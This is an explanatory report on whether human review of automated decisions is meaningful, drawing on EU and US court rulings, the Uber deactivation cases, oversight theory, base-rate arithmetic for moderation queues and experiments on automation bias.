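In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what the firm had to tell her.

An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the city authorities in Vienna decided the firm had told her enough, so she went back to court.

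The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose much more: the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

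The CJEU took a different approach, holding that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and clear enough for the person to contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't use either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

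For Jonas, that could be one sentence: "Without the tablet you share with a banned user, your score would have stayed below the level at which we review accounts." He would then know to write about the tablet instead of defending his messages. But a real abuser would learn from the same sentence to use a different device.

A company that wants to keep such details secret must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The same procedure applies to other people's data, which matters for tracing because the link between Jonas and his predecessor is information about both of them.

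This right to an explanation applies to people subject to an automated decision as defined in Article 22. A company therefore has two reasons to say that a person decided. If it can show real human involvement, it avoids the restrictions on such decisions and owes less explanation under the GDPR, although people can still ask for a copy of their data.

### Uber's fraud team

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud among drivers and sent a signal to a specialised team in Kraków. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber told the Amsterdam District Court in 2021, in the first round of the case, that the team investigated each signal using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber also said that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. The court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the claim.

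The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the case involved four drivers, three from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber had accused them of fraud and closed their accounts without anyone speaking to them or hearing their side.

Uber again pointed to its team in Kraków. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges found that Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. The London barristers at Fountain Court Chambers explain that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated.

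Uber relied on its team's investigations in both courts. The District Court accepted Uber's description of the procedure, but the appeal judges wanted evidence that the employees had done something substantial. Uber's failure to support its claim was enough for them, so they didn't need to find that the drivers were innocent or that the employees were careless. Requiring Uber to provide the evidence seems fair, because only the company has the records of what its reviewers opened, whom they contacted and how often they dismissed a signal.

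The appeal judges also had good reason to care about contact with the drivers. A strange detour can look like fraud in the data even if the driver was avoiding a closed road. Two employees who look at the same data will probably both miss the road closure, so requiring them to agree doesn't help, but calling the driver might.

The court decided a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. WageIndicator reports that the drivers wanted information including the "fraud probability score" that Ola gave them. The District Court had earlier ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), legal scholars at Radboud University, describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal, the judges found that several kinds of decision at the two companies met the test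 for automated decisions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, these included assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts. The Dutch judges were therefore treating a fraud score as a decision eight months before the SCHUFA ruling.

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind the deactivations so that they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. It held that trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything. Six months later, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

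In August 2026, the Dutch regulator, the AP, imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, according to the law firm Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and permanently removed others because of low ratings. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the AP's position that human review must be effective and capable of changing the outcome, and its finding that this was not the case at Uber.

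Uber has appealed and calls the fine disproportionate. It says it stopped the fraud blocks in 2021 and the removals for low ratings in 2022, and that its current policies include human review, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

The temporary blocks are the part of the case most relevant to other services. If the courts uphold the fine, a service that automatically cuts off someone's income won't be able to defend itself just by promising that a person will review the case later. It will need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as necessity for a contract, and the safeguards that come with it.

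### When the police open a file that nobody has viewed

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. The police generally need a warrant to look through someone's private files, but a private company doesn't. The private-search doctrine grew out of cases about parcels that private people had already opened. It allows the police to repeat a private party's search without a warrant as long as they don't go beyond it.

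Hash matching makes it hard to say what the private party has searched. In an opinion of 24 July 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, describes how Google handles suspected child abuse material. An employee or contractor sometimes confirms a match before Google reports it, but the software also sends some reports without human review. A matched file may also differ from the known file. US law doesn't require Google to search for this material, but Google must report any that it actually knows of.

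In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer without a warrant opened email attachments that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. The Ninth Circuit held that the private-search doctrine didn't cover this, because the officer learned what the pictures showed, which was not in Google's report. The court vacated the conviction and reversed the ruling that had allowed the evidence.

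Two other appeals courts had already taken the opposite view. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a detective who opened matched files merely confirmed what the match had indicated. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit allowed the police to open matched files because it was virtually certain what they would find. A Google employee had viewed the original pictures before Google added their hashes to its database. The courts therefore disagree about whether viewing one copy of a file counts as viewing every matching copy.

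The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) sided with the Ninth Circuit. New York police had opened a matched file from Ryan Maher's Gmail account without a warrant, and the judges held that the police had gone beyond what Google had done. Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reports that the court still refused to exclude the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don't Negate 4th* quotes the judges as saying that the match "may well have established probable cause for a warrant". If so, judges will usually grant such warrants, and requiring one will mainly add a short delay and a written record.

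Rulings from 2026 haven't ended the disagreement. On 9 July, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) held in the Brillhart case that Google's automated matching was itself a private search. The government could therefore open the file without a warrant, since doing so revealed nothing new. For now, police may need a warrant to open the same file in New York but not in Florida.

The case of Nico Lowers shows how much can depend on whether an employee looked at a file. Google reported 156 images from his cloud storage, according to Midpage's summary, *United States v. Lowers*. An employee had viewed 31 of them, and software had matched the other 125 to known files. A detective then opened some of those 125 without a warrant. In *United States v. Lowers* (2024), the trial judge in the Eastern District of North Carolina allowed the evidence, finding that Lowers had no expectation of privacy in the files.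 The Fourth Circuit rejected the judge's reasons. *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search* (2026), Daigle Law Group's legal briefing on the case, explains that people can reasonably expect privacy in their private cloud accounts.

These courts generally let the police open a picture without a warrant if an employee has already opened it, even for a second. They don't consider whether she was well trained or judged the picture correctly. Human review can therefore remove a user's warrant protection. But an employee who sees that a picture is harmless can also stop the report from being sent, which surely matters more to an innocent user.

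All of these rulings concern matches with known files. A classifier that flags a new picture gives only a probability, so an officer who opens the picture learns something new. The reasoning in *Reddick*, *Miller* and the Eleventh Circuit's ruling therefore fits such flags poorly. As services rely more on classifiers and language models, it may matter more whether an employee looked at the file before the police did.

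### Authority, access and examination

Suppose Jonas challenged his suspension in a European court and the service replied that a reviewer had made the decision. The reviewer had formal authority because she could choose the sanction. A court could test whether that authority was real by asking how often reviewers reject a flag and what happens to those who do. If they almost never reject one, the SCHUFA ruling would help Jonas argue that the score was the real decision.

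The service would have more trouble showing that she had access to the facts. Her screen didn't show the name of the swimming club, and she never asked Jonas anything. None of the rulings lists what a reviewer must see, and the AP's draft guide is more demanding on this point. But the Amsterdam appeal judges clearly thought it mattered that nobody had heard the drivers, and Jonas could say that nobody had heard him either.

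The service would then have to prove that the reviewer actually examined the case. After the Uber ruling, a log entry with her name and the word "confirmed" would hardly be enough. A record of the messages she opened and a short note of her reasons would be much better evidence. An American court applying the private-search doctrine would ask the much simpler question of which messages she had already read.

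No court in these cases set a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of cases per shift. Judges decide whether the evidence in front of them is good enough, so a service can't work out a safe staffing level from their rulings.

### Who gets to court

Very few people who lose an account sue. The Uber drivers had support from a union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Someone who loses a photo account rarely has such help, even if the photos mean a great deal to them. The rulings therefore can't show how often services suspend people wrongly, or how many reviewers merely approve what the software suggests.

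Regulators and collective actions can make up for some of this. The CJEU said in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for each affected person to object. In a collective action published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also breach Article 22. A successful claim could help many drivers who would not have gone to court alone.

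The American cases are an even worse guide to how often the software is wrong, because the defendants are people whom prosecutors charged after police had found illegal material. Someone whose harmless picture was matched by mistake has no evidence to exclude and probably never appears in such a case, so more rulings like *Wilson* would provide almost no information about false positives.

Courts are also slow. OQ complained to the authority in 2018, and the CJEU ruled in 2023. The Uber fine of 2026 concerns practices the company says it abandoned by 2022, and the appeal is still to come. A service may have replaced both its software and its reviewers by the time a judge examines how the reviewers worked.

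## What theory and arithmetic predict about human review at scale

No court has said how many flags a reviewer can properly check in a day. Researchers have described what a reviewer needs in order to catch a system's mistakes, and simple arithmetic shows how hard that is for a very large service to provide.

### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight match those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power), she knows when to take that action (epistemic access), she is able to carry it out (self-control) and she wants to (fitting intentions). All four are necessary, so a well-informed reviewer with no power to change anything is still ineffective.

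Causal power means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where the overseer's decisions are ignored by default. Jonas's reviewer had some causal power, since she could have left his account open. But if she couldn't also delete the link to the banned account, clearing the flag would have been close to a pseudo-option, because the software could soon have flagged him again. Powerlessness may also affect how people see their job. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than participants who did.

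To choose well, an overseer needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each of her options would lead to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this into three steps: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. In Jonas's case the first step failed, because the name of his swimming club wasn't on the screen. If it had been at the bottom of a long page, a hurried reviewer might have missed it, and a reviewer who knew nothing about youth sport might have seen it and still found his evening messages odd. The overseer should also know how often flags of this kind are correct, so that she can judge how much weight to give them.

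An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom can both take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewers of flags have the opposite problem, because they may have to make hundreds of similar decisions in a shift, some about distressing pictures. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece about government, argues that too little time and high productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. The EU AI Act aims to make overseers aware of automation bias, but a reviewer who knows about the bias still can't do much about it in twenty seconds. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, the Act's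 focus on providers also doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk and gives due weight to everyone's interests. A reviewer with an hourly quota mainly wants to get through the queue. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can improve or worsen oversight. Reviewers who have to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but if only an override requires a written report, they may confirm flags they doubt. Child-safety reviewers may also be far more afraid of missing an abuser than of wrongly suspending a coach, since a missed abuser could end up in the news. Managers can influence some of this through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links a stimulating task and autonomy to self-control, and suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

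Sterz and colleagues require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility too. If Jonas's reviewer had neither the information nor the time to see the mistake, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job, even though her name is in the log.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how far each condition must be met, because that depends on the setting. Their conditions are therefore better for explaining why a particular review failed than for certifying that a review process is good enough.

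### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better conditions would solve the problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts. Twenty restrict or regulate solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found the texts by searching for recent legislation and following up academic papers, news stories and the documentation of certain tools. Ten of the 41 concern controversial American risk-assessment tools. His counts therefore don't show how common each approach is worldwide, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

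He argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. The studies he cites suggest that people often follow software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and that explanations can make them trust bad advice more. He also takes a structural reason from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Organisations usually adopt software because it does a task better than people do, and then they ask the same people to find its mistakes, which is harder than the original task.

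This structural argument applies to some online systems more than others. Services often use classifiers because there are too many messages for people to read, not because the software understands them better. A reviewer who sees the whole conversation may well judge it better than the classifier. But if software links two accounts by combining thousands of small behavioural signals, a reviewer cannot realistically redo the calculation, and Bainbridge's irony applies fully.

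Green's other main objection is that a requirement for human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. Knowing that a person will check it, officials approve a tool they wouldn't trust on its own, and they can blame that person when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Johann Laux, who leads a research project on oversight law at Oxford, describes the same danger in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. He uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame for a machine's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

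Green thinks that if officials would use a system only with frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He adds that even perfect overseers can't fix a system that would still be unjust if it were accurate. For example, someone who believes that no company should scan private messages has no reason to change her mind if a company's reviewers are good at rejecting false flags.

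Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it. That means laboratory tests with ordinary people, then tests with the staff who would use the system, and a plan for monitoring them after launch. The public or a democratically accountable body must then approve the system before the agency uses it. One of Green's models is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

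Green would let the agency automate more when the algorithm is more trustworthy and the decision needs less individual judgement. Comparing a picture with a well-checked list of illegal pictures takes little judgement, so software could do most of the work. Telling coaching from grooming takes a lot of judgement, and if the grooming classifier were also unreliable, Green would leave the decision entirely to people.

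### Replies to Green

An online service would struggle to follow that last recommendation. Green writes mainly about officials such as judges, police officers and social workers, who would still decide each case without the algorithm. If a chat service switched off its grooming detector, nobody would read all the messages in its place, so the service would have to rely on users' reports and would miss unreported abuse. Switching off a bad detector may still be right despite this loss.

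The two sides also define "oversight" differently. Green means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. Gaube and colleagues also include looking for patterns across many decisions to repair the system, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. An employee who notices that shared tablets are producing hundreds of false links can fix the cause for everyone, even if they are no better than Jonas's reviewer at judging individual cases. Evidence that people are bad at checking single outputs doesn't show that they would be bad at finding such patterns. Gaube and colleagues accept, however, that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and that a badly designed role can create an illusion of control.

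Sterz and colleagues warn against rejecting human oversight altogether, since people have caught automated errors in some settings and designers can make this more likely. In one design, the software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has produced more accurate decisions for certain tasks. It would be less dependable against people who keep changing their behaviour to avoid detection, because the software's guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones. A simpler design hides the software's score until the reviewer has formed her own view. Both Green and his critics consider this promising.

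Laux accepts much of Green's criticism but would redesign oversight around the assumption that overseers may fail, an idea he borrows from democratic theory. Democracies have elections, courts and separated powers because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and this institutionalised distrust gives citizens a better reason to trust the system. Overseers of AI can likewise lack skill or have the wrong incentives, whether they influence a decision before it is made or, like auditors, can only correct it later.

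Laux derives six principles from this. An organisation should justify its form of oversight, ideally with tests showing that it works. Auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client. Some decisions should be made by groups rather than individuals. No oversight body should be able to keep extending its own powers. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal or sue. The organisation should publish how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform.

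For the service that suspended Jonas, this could mean slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue and publishing how many they got right. This is probably the most useful reply to Green, because it tests whether reviewers are good at their job rather than assuming they are.

Laux admits that the principles can conflict. Auditors who rotate have less time to build expertise, and a group can amplify its members' mistakes instead of correcting them. He also wrote mainly about public institutions, which generally owe the public more openness than companies do. A company that tests its own reviewers has a reason to publish only flattering results. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, he acknowledges that such testing is slow and costly, while checklists are cheap and easy to scale.

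### A billion items a day

Even excellent reviewers can check only a limited number of flags. Suppose a service handles a billion messages and pictures a day, and one in 10,000 breaks a rule. That makes 100,000 violations and 999,900,000 innocent items. The service can choose between a low threshold, at which the software flags 90% of violations and 0.1% of innocent items, and a high one, at which it flags 60% of violations and 0.001% of innocent items. A reviewer needs one minute per flag. These inputs and the others used below, including the appeal rates, are invented, so the results calculated from them don't describe any real service.

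If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of violations that the software flags and *f* the share of innocent items that it flags, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| Per day | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Violations missed | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Innocent items flagged | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 8% | 86% |
| Review time | about 18,200 hours | about 1,170 hours |

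At the low threshold, the software correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent items, yet 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on finding malicious computer commands, illustrates this effect with an example from the security researcher Stefan Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it wrongly comes back positive for 1% of healthy people. Even if the test finds everyone who is ill, only about 1% of those who test positive have the disease. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they focus on the low false-positive rate and forget how rare the disease is.

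If reviewers spend six hours of each shift on flags and work five days a week, the service needs about 4,200 of them at the low threshold and about 270 at the high one, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the workload. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false-positive rates in network security had fallen only about tenfold in the nearly twenty years since Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

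If the service moves from the high threshold to the low one, it finds 30,000 more violations and spends about 17,000 more hours on review, or 34 minutes per additional violation. Half an hour of review is well justified for finding an adult who is trying to meet a child, but unreasonable for finding an advertisement for fake sunglasses. The service should therefore set separate thresholds for different rules.

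*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* favours more false positives, with human analysts to sift them, over the risk of missing real attacks. This makes sense when a false flag mostly just takes up an analyst's time. On a chat service, it also means that a stranger reads someone's private message. At the low threshold, reviewers would read almost a million innocent items every day, even if they never made a mistake.

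A service can't assume that adding reviewers makes a low threshold safe for innocent users, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they recognise every real violation but wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags. At the low threshold, the service would then punish people for about 50,000 innocent items a day. At the high threshold, it would punish people for 9,999 even if it acted on every flag without review. Reviewers at the low threshold would have to reject 99% of the false flags to match that.

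A second reviewer could reduce the number of wrongful punishments. If each of two reviewers independently confirmed 5% of false flags and the service required both to agree, about 2,500 innocent items would lead to punishment. The second reviewer would check only what the first had confirmed, which would take about 2,300 extra hours. But, as with Uber's two employees, reviewers who see the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real number could stay much closer to 50,000.

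It is also hard to tell from a reviewer's results whether she is reading the cases. At the high threshold, someone who confirms every flag without reading the case will be right six times out of seven. At the low threshold, someone who rejects every flag will be right 92% of the time while letting every violation through.

False-positive rates for single items can also make it hard to see how often one person is flagged. Someone who sends a hundred innocent messages a day would be falsely flagged about every ten days at the low threshold, and would have about a 30% chance of at least one false flag in a year at the high threshold. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as coaches who write to many children.

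One remedy is to wait for several matches before anyone acts. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes Apple's scanning design, which would have alerted the company only after at least thirty matches on one device. Apple would then have compared the pictures using a second, secret hash function, and an employee would have reviewed them. The paper warns that governments could press Apple to lower this threshold. Thirty matches are also weaker evidence than they seem if the photos are similar, such as those from a single holiday.

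Disputes about real scanning laws are often about inputs like these. EDRi's *Open letter* (2023) reports that in July 2023 more than 300 scientists warned EU lawmakers about the harmful side effects of large-scale message scanning. They predicted "millions of errors every day" from scanning the EU messages of just one app. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asks what that estimate is based on, and says that critics had made a similar prediction about PhotoDNA, an image-matching tool, but that the predicted errors never occurred.

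With a billion messages a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about a million errors and a rate of 0.001% about 10,000, so the predicted number of errors depends almost entirely on the rate. Experience with PhotoDNA is of little use in estimating that rate for software that interprets new messages, because matching a known picture is a much easier task.

### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

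Services publish how many appeals succeed, but the share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of decisions that were wrong, as the example shows. Suppose the service uses the high threshold and acts on all 69,999 flags without review, so that 9,999 of its actions, or 14%, are wrong. Suppose also that each action affects a different person, that 20% of the people wrongly sanctioned and 5% of those rightly sanctioned appeal, and that the appeal reviewers decide every case correctly.

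The service then receives about 2,000 justified appeals and 3,000 unjustified ones. It grants the justified ones, so its reversal rate is 40% of appeals, almost three times its error rate. Yet about 8,000 wrong decisions, or 80% of them, stand because the people affected never appealed.

The reversal rate could fall because the service corrects fewer of its mistakes, even if its original decisions are no better. If the service hid the appeal form and only 10% of wrongly sanctioned people found it, while rightly sanctioned people appealed as often as before, the rate would drop to 25% and 9,000 wrong decisions would stand. If the form stayed where it was but appeal reviewers overlooked half of the mistakes, the rate would drop to 20% and 9,000 wrong decisions would again stand.

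There is little reason to expect the reversal rate to match the error rate. The two would match if both groups appealed equally often and the reviewers decided every appeal correctly. People who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but Green points out that many lack the means or knowledge to ask for human review. The service could estimate its error rate by carefully rechecking a random sample of all its actions, whether or not anyone appealed. That sample wouldn't include the 40,000 violations the service missed, since it took no action on them.

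### Narrower monitoring, higher thresholds, more reviewers or more errors

With a given detector, a service can reduce the burden on its reviewers by monitoring less, raising the flagging threshold, hiring more reviewers or leaving more errors uncorrected.

Narrower monitoring works best when violations are concentrated. Suppose a tenth of the items, perhaps messages from adults to children they have only just met online, contained 80% of the violations. If the service scanned only those items at the low threshold, it would find 72,000 violations with 42% precision, and review would take about 2,900 hours. That is 12,000 more violations than it would find by scanning everything at the high threshold, and 900 million items would go unscanned. But the service would have to know which users are children, which may require more personal data. The false flags would also fall on a smaller group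 of people, including Jonas.

A higher threshold protects innocent users and reviewers, but the software misses more violations, and the victims may never learn that it did. Hiring more reviewers can make a lower threshold workable, but it costs money and exposes more private messages to strangers. If the service neither raises the threshold nor hires more reviewers, each reviewer has less time per case and more of the software's mistakes become final.

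*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests combining forms of oversight according to what is at stake. People would approve the system before it runs and supervise it as it runs, but they would decide individual cases only when a case exceeds a certain value or involves a vulnerable group. Human review of every case gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. People who only supervise the system can cover far more cases, but they notice harm to individuals late.

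Reports to the police are an obvious place for individual review. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) explains that services usually have a moderator look at suspected child abuse material before reporting it, because any detector produces some false positives and judging whether content is illegal can require an expert. The paper calls it strange that a few services skip this step.

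Suppose one in ten flags at the high threshold could lead to a ban or a police report. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of these 7,000 cases in the 1,170 hours it would take to spend one minute on every flag. Ten minutes might be enough to find a swimming club's website. The other 63,000 flags would lead to warnings or temporary limits without prior review, and the people who received them by mistake would have to appeal.

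## What experiments show about people checking AI

The calculations in the previous section assumed that reviewers recognise every real violation and wrongly confirm 5% of false flags. Researchers have measured how well people do comparable work, mostly by asking doctors, recruiters, students or paid online workers to judge cases with known answers. Few experiments involve professional moderators, and none of those described here put real users' accounts at risk. This is a weakness of the whole field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that empirical research on oversight relies mainly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

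### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, meaning that it pools the results of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). The researchers expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

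People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

One of the pooled experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

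These results support Green's doubts about asking people to correct software at tasks it does better. They are not a reason to remove people from tasks where people outperform software, which may include judging a whole conversation. The experiments measured only task performance, and a service may have other reasons to involve a person, such as giving the user someone to talk to.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence doesn't show a lasting improvement, however. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working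 with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

AI agents found the papers for *AutoAnalysis*, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the 2024 analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

Results varied so much between experiments that a service can't use either average to predict how its own team of reviewers will do. To find out, it would have to give the same sample of cases to its software alone, to reviewers who can't see the software's verdict, and to reviewers who can. If it tests only the last group, it can't know whether the reviewers add anything.

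### Too much trust, too little trust

Automation bias can be severe even among experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the role of human judgement, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were also affected, though less. It would be surprising if Jonas's reviewer, who had three messages out of context, resisted a wrong score more easily than radiologists with years of training and an image that contains the relevant evidence.

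Better software can also make people less careful. The same paper describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed CVs with AI help. Those given higher-quality AI checked the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given deliberately imperfect AI. A service that improves its detector may therefore lose some of the benefit if its reviewers check less carefully.

People also miss many errors in text written by language models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. The doctors missed omissions about as often as false statements. Their task resembles checking a language model's summary of a flagged conversation, which might leave out the crucial fact that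 the adult is the child's coach. However, the doctors were checking messages to send rather than accusations.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias, in which people defer too much to software, with algorithm aversion, in which they reject it even when they know it is more accurate than human judgement. According to the studies it cites, complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on software, while having to answer to others can reduce automation bias.

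The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report on the experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals received recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic AI that discriminated, and they were equally likely to follow either AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it, according to the centre's EU Policy Lab (2025).

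The professionals "largely ignored AI advice", according to an earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024), so automation bias alone doesn't explain this result. They could have followed both systems equally often without following either very much, but they failed to treat the discriminatory system differently. That is understandable, since one rejected application can look reasonable even if the system rejects too many women. Likewise, a reviewer who sees only Jonas's case can't tell that the detector flags coaches far more often than other adults. Hiring and lending also differ from moderation, where the software flags someone as having broken a rule.

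In a 2023 paper on automation bias, public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add another possibility, "selective adherence", which means following an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. A reviewer might confirm a grooming flag on a man who coaches children but question the same flag on a mother who organises birthday parties. The reviewer's overall rate of agreement with the software wouldn't reveal this, and warning reviewers not to trust software too much might not help, because the problem lies partly in their own assumptions. A service could test for it by giving reviewers cases that differ only in the user's sex, age or background.

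### How rare violations change a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer's mistakes also depend on how often she sees a real violation. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

Extremely rare items can be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who is good at recognising common scams could still overlook a rare form of abuse in the same queue.

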